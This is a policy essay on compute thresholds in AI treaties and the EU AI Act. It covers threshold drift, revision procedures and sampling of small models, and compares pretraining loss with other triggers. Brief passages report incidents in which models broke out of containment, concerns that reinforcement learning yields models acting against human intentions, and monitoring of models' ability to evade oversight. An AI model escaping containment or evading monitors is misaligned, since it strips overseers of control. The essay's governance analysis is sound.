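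The drift formula also gives the length of this warning period, if F₀ is the compute of the large run and T is the compute available to the small developer. If the large run uses 100 times as much compute as the small developer has, and efficiency improves 10× a year, the warning period lasts two years. Cheaper chips shorten it for a developer limited by money. If the compute a dollar buys doubles every two years, the warning period falls to about 1.7 years.

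This works reasonably well for an agreement that monitors large runs but allows them. Testing the leading model reveals a dangerous capability and roughly how much compute it took. The authority can then lower the threshold before smaller developers catch up, and governments can work on defences. Pilz and colleagues suggest, for example, that large developers could use their models to find software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them.

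The argument requires only that the first dangerous model be above the threshold, not that it be the largest. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended thresholds with the stronger claim that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. GPT-5's lead over Grok 4 shows that this is no longer true. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP could therefore miss the first dangerous model as well as its later imitators.

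Recent warning times have been short. Open models with an estimated training compute between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP matched the general scores of closed models three to eight months after those models appeared. One reason is that developers have unequal access to better methods, contrary to the assumption in the simple model. Secret methods lengthen the warning by helping the leader, while distillation shortens it by helping followers. If the leader publishes its model's parameters or someone steals them, the warning ends immediately because nobody then has to repeat the training.

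Some dangers may emerge without a large training run to provide warning. Heim and Pilz give the example of specialised models that predict how viral proteins interact with their hosts. These models don't need much compute, but they could help someone develop a biological weapon. Heim and Pilz also think attackers may have a large advantage over defenders in biology, so even a long warning might not lead to an adequate defence. A few months' warning is more useful in cybersecurity, where a company can fix a flaw and send out an update. But GLM-5.3's exploits for Firefox relied on fixes that had not yet reached users.

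### When the agreement bans large runs

If an agreement bans large training runs, nobody is allowed to train the larger models that could give early warning of a dangerous capability. Under MIRI's draft, the largest legal run is 10^24 FLOP. Suppose a dangerous capability would take 10^26 FLOP with the methods available when the agreement starts. If the required compute fell tenfold a year, a legal run could reach that capability two years later, and no larger model would have shown it first. MIRI would restrict research partly to slow the fall in required compute.

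The authority couldn't use the drift formula to predict the date either, because it wouldn't know F₀. Models trained before the ban show how much compute existing capabilities required. For a dangerous capability that no model has yet reached, the authority would have to guess how far the threshold is below the compute required.

MIRI's draft would still give inspectors some warning within the range it monitors. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 10× a year, they would see what runs of nearly 10^24 FLOP can do two years before runs of 10^22 could match them. The warning would be shorter in practice, because a developer could ignore the duty to report runs above 10^22. A cluster of 16 H100 chips, which the draft leaves unmonitored, could reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days at the speed MIRI assumes. The largest monitored run would then be only ten times the size of a plausible secret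 one, which gives a year's warning at 10× and about seven months at 60×.

That warning could help with a limited danger, such as a model that finds software flaws. It would be of little use against the danger MIRI most wants to prevent, because the first warning could be the disaster itself. *The Closing Window* argues that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, other states may be unable to verify that its owner has deleted every copy. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few chips can run one.

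A ban therefore depends on setting the threshold below the real compute requirement, and on lowering it before efficiency gains close the gap. *The Closing Window* recommends acting conservatively because governments may not recognise the point after which they can no longer restrain AI. Under a monitoring regime, regulators can wait for a large model to fail a test before lowering the threshold, but under a ban they have to lower it on the basis of forecasts or weaker warning signs in smaller models.

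### Hooker's objection and the first filter

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, concluded that existing thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail. Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed number, and that no government had justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. As evidence, Hooker cited small models that outperformed much larger ones, such as Aya 23, which has 8 billion parameters and easily beat the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. On a public leaderboard, a growing number of models with more than 13 billion parameters scored lower than the best smaller model.

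These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they appear, because they rank models by parameter count, which is a poor guide to training compute. Better evidence came later, when open models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP far outscored GPT-4, which was trained with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Heim and Koessler, who defend compute only as an initial filter, replied that Hooker's essay lacked nuance about the purpose of thresholds and misdescribed the laws that use them. They also accepted that thresholds would very likely need updating. Hooker recommended thresholds that adjust automatically, so neither side defended a fixed threshold.

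Their reply is convincing about false alarms, which the capability test can correct, but not about missed models, which are never tested. Hooker warned that a threshold set too high could become "decorative", and a fixed compute threshold gets closer to that each year if the level of capability considered dangerous stays the same.

Their remaining disagreement is about speed. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, and thought that improvements after pretraining were unlikely to let a model match others with orders of magnitude more compute. They suggested that regulators could allow for such improvements by adding a safety margin of about a factor of ten. If all efficiency gains together reduce the compute required for a given capability by 10× a year, that margin would last only a year. Lawmaking often takes longer. New York's legislature passed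 the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the amended version takes effect in January 2027. At the same rate, required compute would fall about 35-fold in that time.

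## How could the compute list be revised in time?

If the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls tenfold a year, a threshold set 10 to 100 times below the original requirement will stay below what that capability needs for one to two years. Within that time, somebody has to notice that smaller runs are becoming dangerous, and governments have to agree on a new threshold and bring it into force. Governments could amend the treaty, let a technical body change the threshold, or include a formula in the treaty that lowers it automatically.

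### Amending the treaty

Treaty amendments are usually slow because countries have to ratify them. Under the ordinary procedure in Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a third of the members must first support a special conference. A majority of all members must then vote for the amendment, with none voting against it. It takes effect only after every country that voted for it has ratified it. The convention has 193 members, so an amendment needs at least 97 ratifications. Members of the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material adopted an amendment in July 2005, and it took effect in May 2016.

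An agreement between the United States and China would need only two ratifications at first, though an American treaty amendment normally needs approval from two-thirds of the Senate. A threshold in the main text could still easily be out of date before its first amendment took effect. Scher and colleagues put numbers in the text of MIRI's draft to make it concrete, but they expect that a real agreement might well leave such details to separate documents.

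### How the chemical schedules change

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a faster procedure for its lists of chemicals, which are in an annex. Article XV lets members change the schedules without ratification, and sets a deadline for each step:

1. A member submits a proposal, and the head of the OPCW, the treaty's administering body, evaluates it within 60 days.
2. The OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 members, makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
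3. If the Council recommends the change and no member objects within another 90 days, the change is approved.
4. It takes effect 180 days after the OPCW notifies members of the approval, unless they choose a different period.

An unopposed change therefore takes about a year. A single objection sends it to the next annual conference of all members, which can decide by a two-thirds majority if it can't reach consensus.

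Members first used this procedure to change the schedules after the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England, on 4 March 2018. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of Soviet-developed nerve agents that the schedules did not list. In October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these agents to Schedule 1. The Executive Council recommended the change 90 days later, on 14 January 2019. The proposal then drew an objection, and Russia proposed its own list, so the decision passed to the annual conference. On 27 November 2019, the conference adopted one decision on each proposal, which together added four entries to Schedule 1. The entries took effect on 7 June 2020.

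The process took 27 months from the attack and almost 20 from the first proposal. But most of the delay came before the attack. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, published structures for Novichok agents in a book in 2008. Members could have proposed listing them at any time in the next ten years, but did so only after the attack.

An AI agreement could copy parts of this procedure by putting the threshold in an annex, giving each step a deadline, and treating silence as consent, but it would need to make revisions faster. The convention could go 22 years without changing its schedules because the listed chemicals stay the same. If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold each year, it would drop by a factor of 10 before even an unopposed revision of the threshold took effect.

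A late revision would also do more harm in an AI agreement than in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Unlisted chemicals are still illegal as weapons, so the delay in listing Novichok agents only postponed declarations and inspections. A model below a compute threshold may face no rules until the threshold changes. An agreement could close part of this gap by listing a dangerous model by name, as the convention lists chemicals, but that wouldn't cover the next small model trained in the same way.

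### Delegating the decision

MIRI's draft would allow much faster changes. The Director-General of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The Council would initially consist of the United States and China, and either could veto the change. If required compute fell tenfold a year, it would drop by less than a fifth in 30 days, so the procedure itself would cause almost no delay.

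The veto is the weak point, because either country could object to a lower threshold, for example if its own companies were training models just below the old one. The higher threshold would then come back after a month. A technical body with delegated power can act quickly, but only while the governments that delegated it agree that it should.

### The European Union's unused power

The EU has already delegated this kind of power to the European Commission. According to the Commission's FAQ on the AI Act, changing the Act generally requires new legislation, but the Commission can change the compute threshold itself. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that this is also a statutory duty. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to update the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, taking account of developments such as algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware.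 The Commission does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU objects within three months, a period either can extend to six.

The duty has no deadline, and its wording doesn't specify whether the threshold should fall to guard against a fixed level of danger or rise as frontier models use more compute, as industry groups have asked.

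A pool of outside experts advised the Commission on classifying general-purpose models from September 2024 to June 2025, and one of their six reports was about compute thresholds, according to the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (February 2026) summarised an internal Commission note, seen by the news service MLex, that made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year. Bertuzzi reported that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update.

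Official sources from later in the year show no change to the threshold. It was still 10^25 FLOP in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a press release for the start of enforcement on 2 August, gave no new threshold. On 18 November, the AI Board, which represents the member states, discussed recent AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, but the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) does not list the threshold among the topics.

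The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which amended many parts of the AI Act, on 19 November 2025, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026). The European Union text of the final regulation is dated 8 July 2026, less than eight months later. Slow procedure therefore can't explain why the EU didn't use its simpler power to change the threshold in that time. The likelier obstacle is disagreement about where the threshold should go, and perhaps a wish to give companies stable rules in the first year of enforcement.

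### Designation on capability in practice

The Commission can also designate a particular model below the threshold without changing the threshold itself. It says in its FAQ that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, so a small model that works well as an agent could qualify.

No official account from August to November 2026 reports that the Commission has designated a model based on capability alone. The Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, so a designation should eventually become public.

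The system for finding such models is also very new. The Commission did not appoint the scientific panel until June 2026. Its 60 experts can alert the Commission to systemic risks. At the panel's meeting on 23 November, members were still scoping their first projects on evaluations, cyber risk, biological and chemical weapons and other dangers, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Before that, the panel had contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models broke out of containment. Those incidents are urgent, but they involve two of the world's best-known developers, which the Commission can identify without a search.

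The AI Office's next project on evaluation has a similar focus. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop in January 2027 on giving outside evaluators employee-like access to a developer's staff, systems and unreleased models. Such access could greatly improve testing of models already in the systemic-risk tier, but it wouldn't help the Commission find models below the threshold.

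### An automatic formula

A formula removes the need for a decision. The treaty could simply divide the threshold by a fixed factor s each year:

T(t) = T₀ / s^t

Here T₀ is the starting threshold and t is the number of years since the agreement began. Choosing s is difficult because estimates of how fast required compute falls vary widely. Suppose the threshold starts at 10^24 FLOP and a dangerous capability needs 10^25, which gives a safety margin of 10. The table shows the margin after two years. If the margin is below 1, a developer can train the dangerous model without crossing the threshold.

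| Yearly cut in the threshold | Threshold after two years (FLOP) | Margin if required compute falls 3× a year | 10× a year | 20× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^24 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 3× | 1.1 × 10^23 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 10× | 10^22 | 110 | 10 | 2.5 |

Cutting the threshold by 3× a year, the rate that MIRI's draft assumes for algorithmic progress, would fail within two years if the true rate were 10×. Cutting it by 10× a year would be safe in all three cases, but if the true rate were only 3×, the threshold would end up 110 times lower than the compute needed for dangerous capability and would cover many harmless models.

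A better design would combine the formula with a technical body. The threshold would fall on schedule by default, and the body could slow or stop the reductions if evidence showed that the threshold was falling too fast. A single country, which can block a lower threshold under MIRI's draft, could then block only a pause in the reductions. Governments might refuse to sign an agreement that tightened automatically, so they would probably want a floor below which the threshold could not fall without a new decision.

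### What a delay costs

The table shows how far required compute would fall during each of these procedures. It leaves out the time needed to notice the problem and prepare a proposal.

| Procedure | Time | Fall at 3× a year | Fall at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical schedules, first Novichok proposal | 20 months | 6× | 44× |
| Chemical schedules, no objection | 12 months | 3× | 10× |
| EU legislation (Digital Omnibus) | under 8 months | 2× | 4× |
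| EU delegated act, objection period only | 3 to 6 months | 1.3× to 1.7× | 1.8× to 3.2× |
| MIRI draft, urgent change | immediate | none | none |
| Automatic formula | immediate | none | none |

A slow procedure can still work if negotiators set each new threshold low enough to last until the next one. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^24 FLOP today and the required compute falls tenfold a year. If a revision takes a year to come into force and then applies for two years, the new threshold has to be 10^21 FLOP to stay effective throughout. If the revision takes 30 days and the next one follows six months later, a threshold of about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP is enough. The faster procedure therefore also benefits ordinary developers, because it allows a threshold about 260 times higher for the same protection.

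### How a revising body could find out

A body with the power to change the threshold immediately still needs to know when it is out of date. MIRI's draft gives its technical body access to models trained with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP and provides for their evaluation. If a model trained with 10^23 FLOP turned out to be dangerous, a ban threshold of 10^24 would clearly be too high. Scher and colleagues expect this monitoring to keep the body "somewhat" up to date with any algorithmic progress made despite the research restrictions.

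The draft's list of approved techniques could also give warning of efficiency improvements. Monitored runs may use only techniques on the list, so a developer who wants to use a more efficient method must get it added first. The body might therefore hear of the improvement before anyone trains a large model with it. It wouldn't get this warning from developers who break the rules, or from runs below 10^22 FLOP, which need no approval and can use any method.

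Below the reporting threshold, an authority has to look for models itself. Open-weight models are the easiest, because the authority can download and test them without the developer's cooperation. For closed models, the authority depends more on tips. The Commission has set up a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers to report violations, and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. These customers may be the first to notice that a small model is surprisingly good at something dangerous, but they have little reason to complain about a model that works well. Insiders can report a violation only if a rule applies to what the developer did.

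### Testing small models at random

Random testing could give the authority some idea of what it is missing. If a share p of small models belongs on the capability list, the chance that n randomly chosen models include none of them is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% sure of finding at least one, the authority needs this chance to be no more than 5%:

n ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − p)

With p at 1%, that takes 299 tests.

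| Share of small models that qualify | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The calculation assumes a perfect test. If evaluators recognised only 80% of qualifying models, they would need 373 tests instead of 299. It also assumes a very large number of models. With only a few hundred, fewer tests are needed because each model ruled out is a noticeable share of the total. For example, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites a 2025 Epoch AI count of at least 201 models trained with 10^23 FLOP or more, and another 126 that might have been. If 3 of those 327 models belonged on the list, the authority would have to test 206 of them to be 95% sure of finding at least one.

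Running 299 tests for one finding would be a lot of work for the Commission's evaluation unit. With the 36 staff that Stan reported, it would come to about eight tests per person. Each test would also have to be long, because a small model may show a dangerous skill only when evaluators let it process tens of millions of tokens.

Testing could also miss some qualifying models. If 299 tests found none, the authority could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of small models qualified, but among 5,000 models, that could still be almost 50. One might be enough to cause a disaster, particularly if anyone could download it.

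Random sampling also requires a list of models to sample from. Developers below the threshold don't have to report their models, so no such list exists. The authority could sample from public collections of open models, but it would learn nothing about closed ones that way.

### Why a real search would be targeted

An authority would get better results by starting with models that are more likely to be dangerous. It could look for models distilled from one on the capability list, training runs just below the compute threshold, and small models with unusually high scores on public tests. Models trained on biological data and small models from developers with a record of strong models would also deserve attention.

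Suppose there are 5,000 small models, 50 of which belong on the list, and that these signs narrow the search to 300 models, including 30 of the 50. One in ten of those 300 belongs on the list, so 29 tests are enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Testing all 300 would find all 30, while the 299 tests in the random search would find about three on average.

The other 20 would be scattered among 4,700 models that showed none of the signs, and the authority would need about 700 random tests to be 95% sure of finding one of them. Those 20 could be the most important to find, since they would reveal an unexpected route to dangerous capability. Developers who knew the signs could also avoid showing them, for example by not publishing test scores. It therefore makes sense to spend most of the effort on a targeted search and keep a smaller random sample as a check. The authority could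 screen many models with cheap automated tests first, then run the expensive evaluations only on those that did well.

One confirmed finding may be enough to revise a threshold. If a model trained with 3 × 10^23 FLOP belongs on the capability list, required compute is at most 3 × 10^23 FLOP, whatever share of other models qualifies. The technical body could then set the new threshold below that number, with a margin for the time until the next revision. It would first have to check the compute figure, including whether the developer had copied any parameters from another model. Otherwise a modified version of a large model could be mistaken for a very efficient small training run.

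### The burden on ordinary developers

Lowering the threshold soon affects people who have nothing to do with frontier AI. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic price of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, a run of 10^23 FLOP costs $70,000 and one of 10^22 costs $7,000, which many university groups and small firms can afford. Scher and colleagues chose 10^22 FLOP as the level where monitoring begins partly so that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost around $500,000 in total in 2025, can finish a run of that size in about a week. If the threshold were 10^21 FLOP, a single H100 could reach it in about 12 days.

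The duties in MIRI's draft would be very heavy at that level, since the American and Chinese inspectors must approve each run on site. If developers did 5,000 such runs a year, the inspectors would have to approve about 20 every working day, around the world. Most of those runs would be harmless, and approving them would take inspectors away from the larger ones.

An authority could avoid much of this by attaching lighter duties to lower thresholds. Small developers might only have to register a model's name, its approximate compute and any teacher it learned from, while the authority fully inspected only larger runs and models it selected. If registration took each developer an hour, 5,000 developers would spend about three working years on it in total. The register would also provide the missing list from which to draw random samples, and would show which small models had learned from a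 dangerous teacher.

Registration has a limit too. Scher and colleagues warn that, if efficiency gains continue, ordinary consumer computers will eventually be able to train dangerous models. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

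## Could another measure replace training compute as the presumption?

Training compute becomes a weaker sign of capability every year, however quickly an authority revises its threshold. An agreement could instead base the presumption on a different measure. A good measure would be available early, ideally before training ends, and would stay closely tied to capability as methods improve. Outsiders could check it without trusting the developer, and the developer couldn't change it without making the model weaker.

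| Measure | Available early? | Checkable by outsiders? | Hard to game? | Tied to capability as methods improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | before the run | yes, from chip records | mostly | less each year |
| Pretraining loss | forecast before, measured during | only with access to the model | no | only for gains in pretraining |
| Compute × efficiency factor | before the run | the compute, but hardly the factor | partly | as well as the factor is chosen |
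| Capability tests during training | during the run | only with access to the model | partly | closely |
| Size of the developer | before the run | mostly, from accounts and chip purchases | partly | loosely |

### How pretraining loss works as a measure

Pretraining loss is the average of −log p_i over n tokens of text that the model has never seen, where p_i is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

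loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p_i

Researchers also call this loss log-perplexity, because perplexity is exp(loss). With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.91 is a perplexity of about 2.5. The model's predictions are then, on average, as uncertain as a choice among two and a half equally likely tokens.

Loss measures part of the result of a training run, so it reflects efficiency gains in pretraining that a compute total leaves out, even when the developer keeps its methods secret. Two runs of 10^24 FLOP look identical on a compute list, but the one with better algorithms or cleaner data will usually have the lower loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who thinks loss is a much better basis for pacing AI than compute alone because efficiency gains explain so much of the recent acceleration.

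Loss is also available fairly early, since developers can track it throughout a run and forecast its final value from smaller runs. However, an authority can't use it to detect a run. A cloud company can see that a customer has used thousands of chips for months, but it can't see the customer's loss.

### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the case for loss as a shared measure on 22 November 2026. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of text. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's published measurements put the loss of GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and that of GPT-4 at about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

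Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. The post proposes that developers commit not to cross "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One suggested milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces the passage.

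These limits would be voluntary commitments among a few leading companies, not a way to sort every model. A treaty could use the same number less strictly, by presuming that a model below a certain loss belongs in a tier and then testing the model.

### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan answered on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve and listing three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The most important is that loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. The table combines figures from Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

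| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss but by 22 points in capability. For comparison, GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 24 points apart on Epoch AI's public index. A loss threshold of 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 but not o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's models show the same effect on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

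Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. A model with very low loss is probably capable, so a loss threshold would raise few false alarms. But it would miss equally capable models with higher loss, and a capability test can't correct that error.

The second drawback is that loss is easy to game. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that Kaplan thinks a developer could change its training to make the measured loss worse without weakening the model. Several critics give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An inspector would notice that trick, but would find it harder to object if a developer stopped pretraining just short of the limit and described the rest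 of its training as post-training.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic also worries that companies waiting at a limit could use the time to find better training methods. Both effects would be weaker if crossing the threshold led only to a test.

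Kaplan would track loss along with the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the numbers. These measures could support a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that developers wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research. But they are a poor substitute for a presumption, because the capability list already measures general capability after training, and auditors can only work inside companies the authority knows about.

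### Would a loss threshold last longer?

A fixed loss threshold would also go out of date, because post-training keeps improving. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, GPT-5.2, released nearly three years after GPT-4, had almost the same loss. Over that time, the best score on Epoch AI's index rose by 28 points. A threshold set slightly below GPT-4's loss would have caught GPT-4.5 but missed nearly all the other progress.

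Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the effect more systematically. The analysis covers 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a line that predicts each model's score on Epoch AI's index from its base model's loss and its release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress happened without any change in loss. If an authority set its loss threshold with a 10-point safety margin, post-training would use up the margin in about 17 months at that rate.

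That isn't obviously better than compute, since *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also attributed about half of yearly frontier progress to better methods. The two estimates cover different models and periods, so comparing them can't show which threshold would last longer, but they give no reason to expect a loss threshold to avoid drift. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws on frontier AI are largely based on the assumption that larger pretraining runs are the path to more capable models. A loss threshold would rest on a form of the same assumption.

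The case for loss is stronger if pretraining has become the main source of progress again. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR. OpenAI had measured the loss of 13 base models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the same private code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70, the top of the range that Pachocki expects to be transformative, would take 2.7 years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one.

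In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation for the change, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once, with plenty of unused compute available. On this view, the steep section of the curve shows OpenAI catching up, and it should level off. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, suspects that the curve's shape comes partly from how OpenAI measured it, and the company admits that its test set is small.

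Capability scores don't show a similar break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis, from a lightly reviewed note, that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output. If loss can fall seven times faster without a matching break in measured capability, and capability can rise 22 points without a change in loss, negotiators would have trouble choosing the loss at which a tier starts.

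### Comparing loss between developers

Loss figures from different companies aren't comparable, partly because loss is averaged per token and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,200 each. If one company's system splits the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other's splits it into 1,600, the reported losses are 0.96 and 0.75. Davidmanheim argues that this is a problem for the proposal, because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI and would appear much closer to any common limit.

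Dividing by characters instead of tokens solves this part of the problem, since both models then have a loss of 0.2 per character. Ivanov made a similar correction. It is also needed when comparing models from the same company. OpenAI changed its token system with GPT-4o, and it isn't clear whether its published curve accounts for the change.

Results also depend on the test text. OpenAI uses its own code because it knows that none of it is on the internet, where a model might have trained on it. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on that model, records a conversation in which OpenAI staff called their internal code their best test set. Anthropic uses different private text, so only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable. Recent models also train more on code, which might exaggerate their progress on a test made of code. Ivanov found that this mattered little. Results on mixtures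 of web text, code and other material agreed closely, although results on single datasets sometimes didn't.

A treaty would therefore need one secret test set for all developers. A developer trying to avoid the presumption would want a bad score, whereas the usual worry with benchmarks is that developers will train on the questions to score too well. If the developer knew the test text, it could train its model to predict that text poorly and leave its other abilities intact.

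The authority could measure a model's loss by collecting newly written text for each measurement and running the model on a machine it controlled. Testing a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 million tokens would take 2 × 10^11 × 10^7, or 2 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute used to train a model of that size on 10 trillion tokens. The difficulty is that the developer would have to let the authority run an unreleased model. MIRI's draft already allows inspectors to request copies of models during monitored runs, so loss could be a useful extra trigger there. It would be much harder to introduce under a law that relies on developers' own notices.

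### The loss of a distilled student

Whether a loss threshold would catch a distilled student depends on when the student learned from its teacher. Busbridge and colleagues found that a student trained on its teacher's probabilities during pretraining can reach a lower loss for the same compute, so a loss threshold could catch it even though its training compute was small.

A rule based on loss would probably miss DeepSeek's distilled models, because DeepSeek trained them on R1's outputs only after pretraining. If the rule measured the base model, the 32-billion-parameter distilled model would have the same loss as the Qwen model it was built from, even though the distilled model is much better at mathematics. Measuring the finished model might not help either, because training it to write solutions to problems need not make it better at predicting web pages or another company's code.

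A student pretrained mostly on teacher-written text could be missed for a similar reason. Such text tends to be cleaner and less varied than human writing, so the student might predict ordinary text badly and still be good at the tasks its teacher demonstrated. Ivanov's data are the closest evidence, but they don't separate distilled models from others. Distillation and reinforcement learning probably each account for some of the 6.9 points a year, in unknown proportions.

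In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) judge that a simple limit on loss would be good but less good than other ways to pace AI development, and that it could be one part of a larger system. The same seems true for a treaty. A low loss could justify testing some models that a compute threshold misses, but a high loss shouldn't exempt a model from testing.

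### Compute multiplied by an efficiency factor

Negotiators could keep counting operations and multiply the total by an agreed factor for better methods, which would give an official estimate of effective compute. If the factor depends only on the date, this is just another way to lower the threshold. With a factor of 10, for example, the rule

10 × training compute > 10^25

covers the same runs as a threshold of 10^24 FLOP. It has all the advantages and problems of the automatic formula.

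Multiplying training compute by an efficiency factor helps only if the factor differs between runs. An agreement might set one multiplier for ordinary training, a higher one for mixture-of-experts models, and the highest for training on a strong teacher's text. The student in the earlier example trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so a distillation factor of 5 would bring its adjusted total to 1.5 × 10^25, above the European threshold. A developer could calculate this total before the run starts, since it knows which methods it plans to use.

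Choosing the factors would be very difficult. Gains change with the size of the run, and gains from different methods often don't multiply. Multiplying Patel and Han's separate figures for the gains from better data and better recipes, for example, would overstate the combined effect threefold. The table of factors would also leave out any method its drafters hadn't heard of, and developers would have a reason to describe their methods as ordinary. An inspector can check compute from chip records, but would need the code and data to check the factor.

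### Capability tests during training

An authority could also test a model partway through training, or predict its final scores from smaller models. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) tried the second approach on eight tasks, mostly tests of knowledge and common sense. The researchers trained a series of small models and extrapolated to two larger ones, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. By the usual rule, those two runs took about 1.7 × 10^23 and 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, well within the range that MIRI would monitor. The predictions were within 2 percentage points of the real scores on four tasks. The average error was 6.9 points on the other four, where scores fluctuated between neighbouring stages of the same run.

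Dangerous abilities are probably harder to predict than answers to multiple-choice questions. A base model usually can't work through a long cyber exercise until post-training has taught it to act as an agent, so an early test could make it look harmless. Evaluators could partly correct for this by giving an unfinished model some quick post-training of their own, which would give a rough idea of what the finished model could do. DeepSeek's distillation showed that such post-training can take very little compute.

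These tests track capability more closely than any other measure here, and they could bring confirmation forward by months. But they can't serve as the presumption alone, because someone must first know about a run and decide that it warrants testing, which is the purpose of the compute list.

### Rules for developers

The last option is to attach the presumption to the developer. Every model from a company above a certain size would be eligible for testing, however little compute it used. California's law does this only in part, because a company that kept every run below 10^26 FLOP would avoid it. A rule based on total research spending, or on all the compute a company uses for AI development, would still apply to that company. It would cover large companies' small student models and the frontier models that Anthropic trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

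Recent proposals for slowing AI development mostly take this form. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei wants legislation to include risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators with employee-like access, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace frontier development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute between uses. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators check the figures from inside the company.

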